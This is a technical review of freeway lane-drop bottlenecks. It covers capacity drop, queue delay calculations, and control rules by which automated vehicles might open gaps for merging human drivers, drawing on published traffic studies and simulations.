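### The edge of breakdown

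Flow alone does not show how close a lane drop is to breakdown. Elefteriadou, Kondyli and St. George (2014), in *Estimation of Capacities on Florida Freeways*, studied a site on Interstate 4 where four lanes become three. They found 87 breakdowns, which they identified by a sharp fall in speed, typically at least 10 mph (16 km/h) from one interval to the next. In the 15 minutes before breakdown, flow averaged 1,796 vehicles an hour per lane and ranged from 1,481 to 2,087. The lowest flow is 0.82 of the average, which is why the boundary is placed near 0.8. These figures cover only periods that ended in breakdown, so they do not show how often traffic got through the same flow without one.

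Hattori and Wada found something similar at a merge on the Hanshin Expressway in Osaka, where traffic broke down at a flow below the capacity they had estimated. They suggest that merging and through vehicles may have disrupted each other, or that merging vehicles may have obstructed the lane until they picked up speed. A yielding vehicle could influence either of these effects.

Density gives a better warning of the capacity drop. Chung, Rudjanakanoknad and Cassidy (2007), in *Relation between traffic density and capacity drop at three freeway bottlenecks*, measured it over a long stretch of road near each bottleneck. Density always rose markedly before capacity dropped. The drop occurred at about the same density each time at a given site, and the density per lane was similar across sites. An automated vehicle can measure the spacing of only a few neighbours, so it would need roadside detectors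 or data from other vehicles to use this signal.

A yield in this state affects far more people than the few drivers behind it. If it causes or prevents a breakdown, it changes the journey of everyone who arrives before the queue clears or would have cleared.

### The standing queue

A vehicle count cannot show whether traffic is queued or flowing freely. If the lane drop discharges 1,800 vehicles an hour, each of the two queued lanes upstream carries about 900, the same as a fairly quiet, free-flowing lane might.

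Speed and density differ enormously, however. At capacity, a lane in this example holds 2,000/108, or 18.5 vehicles per kilometre. In the simplest traffic model, the density in a queue exceeds that by the shortfall in flow divided by the speed at which waves travel back through the queue. With a wave speed of 18 km/h:

density = 18.5 + (2,000 − 900)/18 ≈ 80 vehicles per kilometre

Dividing 900 by 80 gives a speed of about 11 km/h. A free-flowing lane with the same count has 8 vehicles per kilometre and a speed of 108 km/h. The assumed wave speed is realistic because Bertini and Leal (2005) measured wave speeds of 17.6 to 19.2 km/h near London in *Empirical Study of Traffic Features at a Freeway Lane Drop*.

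They also found that the back of a newly formed queue moved upstream at 4.8 to 6.4 km/h. At that rate, traffic one kilometre before the lane drop still flows freely for 9 to 13 minutes after the queue starts. A vehicle that estimates the traffic state only from its surroundings could therefore still be applying a rule meant for free flow as it approaches a queue.

### Why letting one driver in does not shorten a queue

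Suppose a queue discharges at a fixed 1,800 vehicles an hour, so one vehicle passes the lane drop every 2 seconds. The total delay is the sum of the times at which vehicles pass the lane drop, minus the sum of the times at which they would have passed it without a queue. Changing the order of the vehicles assigns the same passing times to different vehicles, which changes neither sum and leaves the total delay the same.

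If a merging driver goes ahead of one through-lane vehicle, the driver gains 2 seconds and the other vehicle loses 2. This can also change when other vehicles in both lanes leave. Suppose 100 vehicles wait in each lane and take turns, starting with the through lane. If the first through-lane vehicle yields and the alternation then continues, all 100 vehicles in the dropped lane leave 2 seconds earlier and all 100 in the through lane leave 2 seconds later. The dropped lane's total gain of 200 vehicle-seconds equals the through lane's loss.

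In this argument, everyone's time is equally valuable. If a bus with 40 people aboard goes ahead of a car with one, the people on the bus save 2 seconds each, or 80 person-seconds in total, and the car's driver loses 2 seconds. A yielding rule could therefore sensibly favour buses even in a queue where yielding saves no total vehicle time.

It also assumes that the queue does not block a junction upstream. *A kinematic wave theory of capacity drop* points out that congestion can also reduce the flow at off-ramps, which delays drivers who were not going through the bottleneck. Letting more drivers in from the dropped lane shortens that lane's queue and lengthens the other, which could unblock an exit or block one.

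The remaining assumption, that the discharge rate stays at 1,800, matters most.

### What a lower discharge rate costs

Suppose 2,200 vehicles an hour arrive for one hour and 1,400 an hour after that. If the lane drop discharges 2,000 an hour, the queue grows to 200 vehicles and takes another 20 minutes to clear. Plotted against time, the number of waiting vehicles forms a triangle, and its area is the total delay:

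½ × 200 vehicles × 1⅓ hours ≈ 133 vehicle-hours

With a 10 per cent capacity drop, the discharge rate is 1,800 vehicles an hour. The queue grows to 400 vehicles, takes another hour to clear and causes 400 vehicle-hours of delay. That is three times the delay without the drop, because the queue grows twice as fast and lasts 50 per cent longer.

| Discharge rate | Longest queue | Time to clear after the peak | Total delay |
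|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 vehicles/h throughout | 200 vehicles | 20 minutes | 133 vehicle-hours |
| 1,900 vehicles/h throughout | 300 vehicles | 36 minutes | 240 vehicle-hours |
| 2,000 for 10 minutes, then 1,800 | 367 vehicles | 55 minutes | 338 vehicle-hours |
| 1,800 vehicles/h throughout | 400 vehicles | 60 minutes | 400 vehicle-hours |

Postponing the capacity drop by ten minutes saves about 62 vehicle-hours, and postponing it by one minute saves more than 6. By comparison, opening a gap for a merge at 50 km/h added 38 vehicle-seconds of delay at a flow of 1,800, or about a hundredth of a vehicle-hour. The capacity drop also makes the queue more likely to block a junction, because with the densities calculated above, the queue reaches back about 2.9 km after an hour instead of 1.6 km.

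Yielding cannot prevent a queue in this example, because the demand of 2,200 vehicles an hour exceeds even the higher capacity. It could prevent one at a demand of 1,950. No queue forms if the road keeps carrying up to 2,000 vehicles an hour, but a breakdown that cuts the outflow to 1,800 causes 103 vehicle-hours of delay, again assuming that arrivals fall to 1,400 after an hour.

The evidence that the capacity drop can be postponed or reversed comes from limiting how many vehicles gather near the bottleneck. *Understanding and Mitigating Capacity Reduction at Freeway Bottlenecks* studied two sites, one of them a lane reduction, and concluded that controlling this number could restore the lost capacity, or postpone or avoid the loss. Cassidy and Rudjanakanoknad (2005), in *Increasing the capacity of an isolated merge by metering its on-ramp*, used signals on the ramp to hold vehicles back.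 Outflow had begun to fall when a queue formed in the lane beside the ramp. Once metering eased that queue, high outflows often returned, though never for more than 13 minutes. In the example, 13 minutes at the higher rate would save about 80 vehicle-hours if they came at the start, and much less if they came near the end.

A yielding vehicle does not reduce the number of arrivals, so these results apply to it only by analogy. They show that the discharge rate can change, but not that a single gap can change it. Hattori and Wada also give a reason to expect little from a single yield once a queue has formed. They prove that in their model the outflow always returns to the same reduced level, whatever speed the vehicles start from, so a lasting improvement would require people to merge differently from then on.

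Even a small loss of time at the lane drop delays every vehicle queued behind it, because vehicles in a queue have no spare headway to absorb the loss. One hour into the 1,800-vehicle example, another 1,800 vehicles will pass before the queue clears. If 2 seconds go unused at the lane drop, each of them waits 2 seconds longer, a total of one vehicle-hour. A yielding vehicle causes this delay if it leaves a gap that nobody takes and that is still open when it reaches the lane drop.

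Yielding could also save time by letting a merging driver keep rolling. For a through lane moving at 11 km/h, the void formula gives a void of about 0.8 seconds when a driver merges from a standstill and about 0.1 seconds when the driver merges at 7 km/h. This difference would save up to a third of a vehicle-hour at that point in the queue. The actual saving is probably smaller, because counting the full void overstates the loss in dense traffic. There is no such saving if drivers already take turns without stopping.

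### Capacity drops measured on real roads

Measurements suggest that a lane drop's capacity falls by roughly 5 to 15 per cent once a queue forms, although the figure depends heavily on the method. Bertini and Leal plotted cumulative vehicle counts from archived data recorded by detectors in the road surface, so that a change in slope marked a change in flow. They found that traffic left the queue at a rate about 10 per cent below the flow just before the queue formed. The average discharge rate varied little from day to day, and results from a lane drop in Minneapolis supported the findings.

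*Capacity drop* (Yuan, Knoop and Hoogendoorn, 2015) examined a four-to-three lane drop on the A4 motorway in the Netherlands. *Statistical and Simulation Models of Freeway Work Zones* (Yeom, 2015) compared averages from published studies of American lane closures.

| Site | Data | Flow before the queue, per lane | Discharge rate, per lane | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane drop near London (Bertini and Leal) | road detectors | not stated | not stated | about 10% |
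| Four lanes to three, I-4, Florida (Elefteriadou and colleagues) | road detectors, 87 breakdowns | 1,796 vehicles/h | 1,700 vehicles/h | 5% |
| Four lanes to three, A4, Netherlands (Yuan and colleagues) | road detectors, 3 days | not stated | 1,740 to 2,000 vehicles/h | varies with queue speed |
| Lane closures at US work zones (Yeom) | pooled published studies | 1,719 cars/h | 1,489 cars/h | 13% |
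| On-ramp merge, Osaka (Hattori and Wada) | vehicle paths, 1 hour | 1,396 vehicles/h | 1,283 vehicles/h | 8% |

Across the 87 breakdowns in the Florida data, the drop is 5 per cent when measured from the average flow over the last 15 minutes before breakdown, but 22 per cent when measured from the highest single minute in that period. Elefteriadou and colleagues recommend measuring from the 85th percentile of the 15-minute averages, which gives a drop of 12 or 13 per cent. The 15-minute average is the safest choice for estimating the delay that yielding might prevent, because a road cannot sustain its highest one-minute flow for an hour.

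Yeom's 13 per cent drop is about twice the 5 to 7 per cent that Yeom cites for freeways without roadworks. But the flows before and after breakdown come largely from different studies, so part of the drop may reflect differences between sites. At the Missouri work zone described earlier, where both flows were measured in one place, the drop was 17 per cent.

The location of the detectors matters too. *Extended bottlenecks, the fundamental relationship, and capacity drop on freeways* (2011) found that subtle effects on flow and speed continued more than a mile beyond a lane drop. It is hard to represent a bottleneck that long with measurements at one point.

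Yuan and colleagues list earlier estimates of between 3 and 18 per cent for bottlenecks of all kinds, including 8 to 10 per cent from Cassidy and Bertini. Wang and colleagues cite 3 to 20 per cent for weaving sections. A designer without local data could reasonably start from 10 per cent at a permanent lane drop, but should also test the yielding rule at 5 per cent.

Yuan and colleagues also found that the discharge rate rose with the speed of the queue. On the A4, congestion moving at 6 to 13 km/h released 5,220 to 5,400 vehicles an hour into three lanes, and congestion moving at 29 to 34 km/h released 5,700 to 6,000. With data from an on-ramp on the A12 added, the best-fitting line was:

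discharge rate over three lanes = 5,000 + 29 × queue speed in km/h

Higher outflow may cause a queue to speed up, rather than the reverse, so speeding up the queue may not increase its outflow. When a lane drop releases more vehicles each minute, the queue behind it moves faster. In the two-lane example, raising the discharge rate from 1,800 to 2,000 would itself lift the queue's speed from about 11 to 13 km/h.

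### Why the discharge rate falls

The explanation of the capacity drop that most favours yielding is that slow-merging vehicles leave voids ahead of them. If these voids cause most of the drop, helping drivers merge faster should recover much of the lost capacity. Chen and colleagues note that several studies based on this mechanism have produced capacity drops consistent with measurements.

Jin proposed another mechanism, in which a vehicle reduces capacity by occupying two lanes while it changes between them. Hattori and Wada express this as a loss of road space. If lane changers take up an extra share η of the road, a road with l lanes works as if it had l/(1 + η) lanes. Suppose a vehicle takes 50 seconds to cross the merging area and half of all vehicles spend 4 of those seconds straddling the line. The average is 2 seconds in 50, so η is 0.04 and two lanes work like about 1.92. Yielding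 cannot reduce the number of lane changes at a lane drop, because every driver in the dropped lane has to make one, but it could shorten them if a driver with a clear gap crosses more quickly than one who edges in. Jin and Laval have since combined the two mechanisms in a single framework, so they can be compatible.

A capacity drop may not require merging. One of the two sites in *Understanding and Mitigating Capacity Reduction at Freeway Bottlenecks* was a bend where no lane ended, and it also lost flow once a queue had formed. This favours the other main explanation, slow acceleration out of the queue, which yielding cannot fix. In Hattori and Wada's model, which includes this effect, the capacity drop grows from 26 to 34 per cent when the maximum acceleration falls from 2 to 1 m/s².

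The amount of merging does make some difference, though. At merges in the Minneapolis–St Paul area, *Empirical observations of capacity drop in freeway merges with ramp control* found that the size of the drop depended on the ratio of freeway to ramp flow. Yuan and colleagues quote its figures for one on-ramp, where capacity dropped by about 8 per cent at the lower ramp flow and about 15 per cent at the higher. If only half of a capacity drop comes from merging, perfect yielding could raise the discharge rate in the example from 1,800 to 1,900. That would still save 160 of the 267 vehicle-hours, because the first increases in discharge rate shorten the queue most.

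The road layout also affects how much capacity can be recovered. In Hattori and Wada's model, lengthening the narrowing from 100 metres to a kilometre cuts the capacity drop from 26 to 7 per cent, and narrowing four lanes to three instead of two to one cuts it to 16 per cent. The model represents a gradual loss of road width rather than individual merges, so it is only weak evidence that spreading merges along the approach would help.

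### Waves that start with a yielding vehicle

A vehicle that brakes to open a gap makes its follower brake too, and the slowdown travels upstream until spare headway absorbs it. Tang and Hu describe two waves after a slow merge, the first of drivers slowing down and the second of drivers speeding up again. The disturbance ends where the second wave catches the first, which may never happen in saturated traffic.

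The number of vehicles that a yielding vehicle delays grows quickly as through-lane flow rises. Based on the spare headway calculated earlier, when a vehicle makes room for a merge at 25 m/s, the delay reaches 3 vehicles at a flow of 1,500 vehicles an hour, 9 at 1,800 and 43 at 1,950.

Real drivers make this worse because they tend to brake a little harder than the car ahead. If the yielding vehicle slows from 30 to 27 m/s and each follower loses 5 per cent more speed than the one before, the loss grows from 3 to only 3.5 m/s after 3 vehicles. After 43, it reaches 24 m/s, leaving traffic moving at about 6 m/s. The 5 per cent is an illustrative assumption, but Chen and colleagues cite numerous field studies in which lane changes triggered stop-and-go waves that grew as they travelled.

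The size of the disturbance therefore depends on how abruptly the vehicle slows. At 1,800 vehicles an hour, it has to fall back about 54 metres to make room for a merge at 25 m/s. If it does this over 20 seconds, it travels 2.7 m/s slower on average, but over 5 seconds it has to travel nearly 11 m/s slower, a much larger disturbance for the same gap.

Yielding should be judged against the wave that would have formed without it. A driver who forces a merge at 50 km/h makes the follower slow by about 16 m/s, so yielding is clearly the milder disturbance if it slows the automated vehicle by 3 m/s. Yielding has no benefit when the automated vehicle has to slow as much as the merging driver would have made it slow. It creates an unnecessary wave if the driver would have found a gap and merged at speed.

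The effect of yielding also depends on whether a queue already exists. Bertini and Leal found that stop-and-go waves within the queue did not affect the flow downstream of the lane drop, presumably because enough vehicles were still waiting near the front to use every slot. So a vehicle that yields well back in a standing queue may start a wave that is unpleasant and wastes fuel but does not add to total delay.

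Before a queue forms, the same wave can make traffic worse. On two of the three days that Yuan and colleagues studied on the A4, a standing queue formed at the lane drop when a stop-and-go wave passed through. They had selected days with this pattern, so their data can't be used to estimate how often it happens. Those waves came from downstream, whereas a yielding vehicle's wave starts upstream of the lane drop and moves away from it. Any harm would come from later drivers arriving in slow, uneven groups and merging from a lower speed.

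Near capacity, whether yielding reduces total delay depends on very small changes in the risk of breakdown. At a flow of 1,950, making room for a merge at 25 m/s causes about 43 vehicle-seconds of direct delay, while the breakdown calculated above causes 103 vehicle-hours. Yielding is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that breakdown by more than about 1 in 8,700. If the braking instead raises the chance by that much, it adds about another 43 vehicle-seconds of expected delay. No road trial could measure an effect that small for a single gap, so a rule for near-capacity traffic has to be tested over whole rush hours, by counting how often traffic breaks down with and without it.

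## Opening the gap: when, where, how wide and for how many

A yielding vehicle makes six decisions for each merging driver. A mistake in any of them can turn the saving into a loss. Most of these mistakes are visible in recorded data.

| Decision | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a driver who must merge | The vehicle does not know that the lane ends | It holds its speed, then brakes hard near the lane drop |
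| Predict whether a natural gap will serve | It helps a driver who already had a gap | The driver merges elsewhere and the new gap stays empty |
| Choose the place and size of the gap | The gap opens ahead of the driver or behind | The driver brakes or speeds up to reach it |
| Slow down | The vehicle brakes too sharply | Followers lose more speed than the vehicle itself |
| Confirm that the driver has taken the gap | The driver does not notice it, or a second driver follows the first | The gap reaches the lane drop empty, or the vehicle has to slow again |
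| Close up or give up | The vehicle waits too long, or closes up while the driver is moving over | The space ahead keeps growing, or the driver swerves back |

### From noticing the driver to closing up

Every driver in the dropped lane has to leave it, so an automated vehicle can easily infer that they intend to merge, provided it knows that the lane ends. *Courtesy Lane Selection Paradigm* (2025), a patent text, describes a vehicle that finds tapering lanes in map data and then uses its sensors to look for a merging vehicle. That should work at a permanent lane drop, but the map may not show a recent closure for roadworks. *Cooperative Automated Driving for Bottleneck Scenarios in Mixed Traffic* (Baumann, Beyerer and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the bottleneck's location comes from online maps or from connected vehicles that have already passed the obstruction.

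Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, offer a usable test of whether a natural gap is adequate for merging. The automated merging vehicle calculates how hard its new follower would have to brake if the merge had already happened. If that braking is within the follower's limit, the merging vehicle checks that the time gaps ahead and behind are both long enough. If the gap behind is too short, it requests more room from the follower. A yielding vehicle could run the same test for a human driver, but it would have to estimate how small a gap that driver will accept.

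When an automated vehicle predicts whether a driver will merge without being given more room, it should allow for the driver recognising that it is automated. In *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow*, the simulated driver accepted a much smaller gap in front of an automated vehicle than in front of a human-driven one. A prediction fitted only to human traffic would therefore make the vehicle open gaps for some drivers who were about to merge anyway.

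Merging speed largely determines the size of the gap, as Chen and colleagues' formula showed. The gap's location depends on where the driver will be when the gap is ready. In *Improving Freeway Merging Efficiency via Flow-Level Coordination of Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhu, Tasic and Qu (2021) match large gaps on the main road to groups of ramp vehicles in size, speed and arrival time, which is possible because their method controls both streams. But nobody controls a human driver's arrival time, and a driver travelling 5 m/s slower than a gap falls 50 metres behind it in 10 seconds. Tying the gap to the driver's position is therefore safer than tying it to a fixed point on the road.

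For slowing down, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World-Model-Guided Plan Search for Cooperative Mixed-Traffic Control at Bottlenecks*, use a simple rule with a built-in limit:

requested acceleration = (target speed − current speed) / control interval, kept between −d and a_max

Here d is the hardest braking the plan allows. If the control interval is short, the vehicle brakes at that limit until it reaches the target speed, so the limit largely determines how abrupt the manoeuvre feels. Slowing from 30 to 27 m/s takes 6 seconds at 0.5 m/s² but 1 second at 3 m/s².

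A human driver sends no message to confirm that they have seen the gap. Baumann and colleagues expect a yielding vehicle to flash its headlights and then watch how people respond. Their vehicles can also recognise without a message that a driver has stopped to let them go, but probably with some delay. At a lane drop, the signs that a driver is taking the gap are an indicator, a drift towards the line and finally the crossing itself. Until the driver crosses the line, the automated vehicle has to be ready for them to change their mind.

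A yielding vehicle also needs a limit on how long it will wait. Peng and colleagues release a vehicle after a planned holding time, or earlier if it reaches the lane drop. *Cooperative Lane Changing in Mixed Traffic can be Robust* (Li, Chavez Armijos and Cassandras, 2023) rules out any lane change that would take more than 15 seconds. A vehicle moving at 27 m/s covers about 400 metres in that time, so a yielding vehicle with the same limit would have to start yielding at least that far before the lane drop.

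### Cooperative Car-following and Merging

The gap-creation rule from Jiang and colleagues described earlier belongs to a control law called Cooperative Car-following and Merging (CCM), which combines several of these decisions. The law sets an automated vehicle's acceleration from the movements of its leader, the nearest vehicle ahead in either lane:

acceleration = k₀a_L + k₁(v_L − v) + k₂(r − η − τv)

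a_L and v_L are the leader's acceleration and speed, v is the vehicle's own speed, r is the distance between the two vehicles, η is the distance to keep at a standstill, and τ is the target time gap. The first term copies the leader's acceleration, the second reduces any difference in speed, and the third corrects the distance. If the leader does not broadcast its movements, the vehicle cannot measure the leader's acceleration reliably, so the first term is dropped and the other two become weaker.

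| Nearest leader | k₀ | k₁ | k₂ | η | τ | Target distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasts | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 2.0 m | 1.0 s | 32 m |
| Broadcasts, human driver in the dropped lane | 1.0 | 0.58 | 0.1 | 2.0 m | 2.0 s | 62 m |
| Does not broadcast | none | 0.27 | 0.013 | 7.6 m | 1.7 s | 58 m |
| Does not broadcast, human driver in the dropped lane | none | 0.27 | 0.013 | 7.6 m | 2.0 s | 68 m |

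The rows with a human driver in the dropped lane describe the courtesy condition, which applies only to automated vehicles in the through lane. Human drivers in the through lane follow the simulator's ordinary model.

The merging rule divides the approach into two zones. In a metering zone 100 to 200 metres long, nobody may change lanes while the automated vehicles adjust their distances. Vehicles then change lanes in the merging zone.

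With the published settings, the courtesy gap opens much faster behind a driver who broadcasts than behind one who does not. Suppose an automated vehicle is at its normal distance when the courtesy condition takes effect. If the driver ahead broadcasts, the target distance increases by 30 metres and the control law commands braking at 3 m/s². Otherwise, the target increases by 9.4 metres and the commanded braking is only 0.12 m/s². At 30 m/s, the vehicle crosses a 200-metre metering zone in about 7 seconds. In that time, if the driver ahead keeps a steady speed, the vehicle opens about 16 of the 30 extra metres in the first case and about 1.5 of the 9.4 in the second. Most drivers today broadcast nothing, so the rule would need a longer approach or a stronger response to distance to work for them.

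The law also controls only the space behind the merging driver. If that driver is level with another car in the through lane, they cannot merge even when the yielding vehicle holds its distance perfectly. Jiang and colleagues point out that sensor-only following also tends to amplify changes in the leader's speed, so automated followers without radio links may make a braking wave worse.

#### Results with automated vehicles only

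Jiang and colleagues tested CCM in the traffic simulator VISSIM on a two-lane work zone with the right lane closed. They compared it with ordinary human traffic, the New England Merge and cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC), in which each vehicle follows only the vehicle ahead in its own lane. They ran CCM and CACC at target gaps of 1.7 and 1.0 seconds to separate the effect of the method from the effect of closer following. The demand figures are totals for both lanes.

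| Control | Delay at 1,200 vehicles/h | Delay at 1,600 vehicles/h | Delay at 2,000 vehicles/h | Throughput at 2,000 vehicles/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, human drivers | 1.9 s | 24.9 s | 374.9 s | 1,754 vehicles/h |
| CACC, 1.7 s | 1.6 s | 21.8 s | 396.7 s | 1,665 vehicles/h |
| CACC, 1.0 s | 0.2 s | 1.5 s | 80.3 s | 1,964 vehicles/h |
| New England Merge | 5.5 s | 9.7 s | 80.9 s | 1,915 vehicles/h |
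| CCM, 1.7 s | 0.7 s | 11.5 s | 11.7 s | 1,944 vehicles/h |
| CCM, 1.0 s | 0.0 s | 0.0 s | 0.0 s | 1,980 vehicles/h |

At 2,000 vehicles an hour, following the nearest vehicle in either lane cuts the average delay per vehicle from 397 to 12 seconds without changing the target gap, which is the method's strongest result. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, there is almost nothing to gain, and the New England Merge increases the average delay.

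Jiang and colleagues describe CCM as best at all three levels, but only the version with the 1.0-second gap is. At 1,600 vehicles an hour, CCM with the 1.7-second gap causes more delay than the New England Merge and passes only 1,548 vehicles an hour, the fewest of any method. The result is odd, because the same version does almost as well at 2,000. Jiang and colleagues don't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether this is a real weakness or chance.

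The simulated human baseline also looks worse than real traffic would. The through lane kept flowing while cars stood in the dropped lane, some for a very long time. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers would become more aggressive and force their way in.

More importantly for yielding, the courtesy condition never applied in the controlled runs, because none of them included a human driver.

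#### Results with human drivers

The courtesy condition does apply in the mixed-traffic runs. When all the human drivers broadcast their movements, average delay fell steeply as the share of automated vehicles rose from zero to 20 per cent, and slowly after that. Busier roads needed a larger share to reduce delay substantially. At low traffic volumes, a small share reduced delay as much as full automation.

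The apparent turning point at 20 per cent depends on the broadcasting. Jiang and colleagues varied it at a demand of 2,400 vehicles an hour:

| Automated vehicles | Delay if no human drivers broadcast | Delay if half broadcast | Delay if all broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 359 s | 207 s | 99 s |
| 50% | 69 s | 55 s | 54 s |
| 80% | 24 s | 22 s | 23 s |

With 20 per cent automation and no broadcasting, the average delay is still six minutes. Raising the automated share to 50 per cent cuts that delay by more than 80 per cent, so delay keeps falling steeply well beyond 20 per cent automation when the other cars do not broadcast. Some of the gain from broadcasting comes from automated vehicles following broadcasting cars more closely, rather than from making room for merging drivers.

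On a road with three or more lanes, CCM could waste space because each automated vehicle would keep its distance from the nearest car, even one in a lane that will never merge with its own. Jiang and colleagues suggest assigning vehicles to separate virtual lanes. CCM also has no time limit and no cap on how many drivers one vehicle lets in.

### A cap on the number of drivers

Baumann and colleagues' rule has such a cap. It is for a two-way street where an obstruction blocks one lane, so drivers in that lane have to use the oncoming lane to pass it. Traffic can move in only one direction at a time, and drivers in the free lane have priority. The rule covers only dense traffic, in which nobody can pass from the blocked lane unless someone yields. It applies to a lane drop only by analogy.

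Each connected automated vehicle in the free lane has a limit, d_max, which its passengers would probably choose. It is the largest number of vehicles that they are willing to let pass. The rule works as follows:

1. The first such vehicle to reach the obstruction invites connected vehicles in the blocked lane to cooperate, and they reply with their places in the queue.
2. It selects the one furthest back within its limit and asks it to stop on reaching the obstruction.
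3. If that vehicle agrees, the free-lane vehicle stops and lets the queue ahead of it through.
4. The selected vehicle stops at the obstruction, and the free lane moves again.

Suppose d_max is 5 and the connected vehicles are second, fourth and seventh in the blocked queue. The fourth agrees to stop, and the three vehicles ahead of it pass. Without that agreement, human drivers might keep following each other through, and the yielding vehicle could wait a long time. If no vehicle within the d_max limit agrees to stop, the vehicle in the open lane does not yield.

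Baumann and colleagues do not identify an optimal threshold. In their simulations, each vehicle draws its threshold at random between 1 and an upper bound, which they set at even values from 4 to 20. They combined these bounds with different shares of connected vehicles, different levels of human politeness and two versions of the rule. They ran each of the 11,016 combinations for 50,000 turns, where a turn is one vehicle passing or one change of direction.

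They measured how evenly the two directions shared the road, and did not measure delay:

balance = 2 × (vehicles from the free lane / all vehicles) − 1

A balance of 0 means equal shares, and 1 means only the free lane moves. As the share of connected vehicles approached 100 per cent, the balance approached 0. Where human drivers in the free lane rarely yielded, each extra percentage point of connected vehicles beyond 10 per cent lowered the balance by about 0.01.

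A low cap can make the balance worse. In one case, human drivers in the blocked lane typically passed in groups of eight or more, and the balance was 0.08. When 10 per cent of vehicles were connected, those with low limits cut the groups short. The balance rose above 0.22, and the free lane's share grew from 54 to 61 per cent.

A high cap can also fail, because in the simpler version of the rule a vehicle that has yielded then invites up to d_max vehicles behind it to follow, however few have just passed from the blocked lane. If cautious drivers in the blocked lane use only two of ten places, the free lane can still send ten vehicles. The other version counts the vehicles that passed and gives the free lane the same number, which balances the lanes better.

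At a lane drop, it would make sense to set the cap in seconds. With the earlier figures for 1,500 vehicles an hour and merges at 50 km/h, a yielding vehicle loses 3.4 seconds by letting in one driver, 5.2 by letting in two and 7.0 by letting in three. A cap of 6 seconds would therefore allow two. Small groups also waste less time at a lane drop than on Baumann and colleagues' street, where the road has to clear before traffic can flow the other way.

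### How much other people's time should count

A cap limits what the yielding vehicle can lose, but it takes no account of what anyone else gains. The usual way to include that gain is to add a weight, w, to the vehicle's objective:

cost = own delay + w × other people's delay

The weight w sets how much a vehicle counts other people's time relative to its own, from not at all at w = 0 to equally at w = 1. The politeness factor in MOBIL is a similar weight, but it applies to the vehicle that changes lanes. Social value orientation, a measure borrowed from psychology, expresses the same trade-off as an angle θ, with cos θ as the weight on oneself and sin θ as the weight on others. w is then tan θ, so the weights are equal at 45 degrees. In a learned policy, the weight appears in an altruistic reward, which adds a share of other vehicles' speed or time to the vehicle's own score during training.

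This example applies the earlier formulas to a flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour. If an automated vehicle opens a gap for a merge at 25 m/s, it loses 1.8 seconds and its followers lose 7.3 vehicle-seconds. If it holds its speed and the driver merges behind it at 20 m/s, the through lane loses 16 vehicle-seconds and the merging driver loses 2 seconds. Yielding therefore saves other people 18 − 7.3 = 10.7 vehicle-seconds. If the vehicle gives other people's delay a weight of w relative to its own, yielding is worthwhile when 10.7w > 1.8, or w > 0.17. A vehicle with a weight of 0.1 holds its speed, and one with a weight of 0.25 (an angle of about 14 degrees) yields.

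That assumes the vehicle can predict with certainty what the driver will do. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the driver would have found a natural gap and delayed nobody. The expected gain to others from yielding falls to 9 − 7.3 = 1.7 vehicle-seconds, and even a vehicle with w = 1 narrowly decides not to yield. If the chance of a slow merge is only 40 per cent, yielding makes others lose time on average, so no weight justifies it. In this example, predicting the driver's behaviour better matters more than using a higher weight.

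Which drivers a controller counts as "other people" also matters. Larsson, Keskin and colleagues (2021), in *Pro-social control of connected automated vehicles in mixed-autonomy multi-lane highway traffic*, put a weight, κ, on how far the human drivers behind an automated vehicle are from their target speed and on how smooth their ride is. In a single-lane simulation, the selfish version reduced total acceleration by 3.4 per cent, and κ = 1 reduced it by a further 2.1 percentage points. But the controller predicts that human drivers will stay in their lanes, so it cannot account for a merge or the benefit of making room for one. At a lane drop, a higher κ could discourage yielding, because it gives more weight to the followers' delay but none to the merging driver's.

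Jiang, Xie and Evans use speed instead of time and compare rules based on different moral principles. Under egoism, a vehicle yields if it would lose less speed than its courtesy level allows. Under local utilitarianism, it yields if the merging vehicle would gain more speed than the yielding vehicle would lose. Under their version of altruism, the decision depends only on the merging vehicle's gain, but the vehicle yields when that gain is below the courtesy level, so it refuses the vehicles that would benefit most.

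| Rule | Yielding vehicle loses 3 m/s, merging vehicle gains 11 | Yielding vehicle loses 6 m/s, merging vehicle gains 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Egoism, courtesy level 5 m/s | yields | refuses |
| Altruism, courtesy level 5 m/s | refuses | yields |
| Local utilitarianism | yields | refuses |

Local utilitarianism performed best for mobility, safety and fairness in their simulations of a corridor with a work zone and three weaving areas. All the vehicles were automated, so the results apply only by analogy when human drivers are merging. The rule also considers only two vehicles, so in the example above it would ignore the followers' delay, which is four times the yielding vehicle's.

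A weight can also delay one group for everyone else's benefit. Peng and colleagues guard against this by rejecting any plan that adds more than 10 seconds to the average delay of any group, such as human drivers or everyone who started in a particular lane. A designer could combine this limit with a weight.

Changing the weight may have little effect when few vehicles use it. In Wang and colleagues' model of a weaving section, total delay stays flat over ranges of penetration rate and falls only at certain thresholds, because selfish human drivers adjust to the automated vehicles. Those thresholds depend on the mix of selfish and altruistic preferences. Drivers have fewer ways to adjust at a lane drop, since those in the dropped lane must leave it.

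### What a design needs to know about the merging driver

Fixed rules need the least information. CCM, for example, needs the driver's position and speed, whether the car is human-driven and, ideally, its acceleration. It does not predict the driver's intentions, so it cannot get them wrong, but it also opens gaps for drivers who do not need them.

Optimising a merge requires a model of the human driver. Li and colleagues' controller plans how an automated vehicle moves into a faster lane, where a second automated vehicle is travelling ahead of a human driver. The first vehicle can merge between the two, or the second can slow down and let it in ahead of both. To plan a merge in front of the human, the controller assumes that this driver wants to keep a preferred speed, avoid sharp acceleration and stay clear of the merging vehicle. It then recalculates each vehicle's best response in turn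 until the plans stop changing.

Whether it is better to merge ahead of both the human driver and the automated vehicle in front, or between them, depends on the distance separating the two. At 20 metres, merging ahead of both scores 3.99 on a scale that combines time, energy and speed (lower is better), against 4.37 for merging between them. At 40 metres, the scores are 4.69 and 4.37. Interpolating between the published values puts the switch at about 31 metres. Merging ahead of both takes longer (5.3 seconds against 3.4 at 20 metres), but the human driver's preferences no longer matter because that driver follows the automated vehicle.

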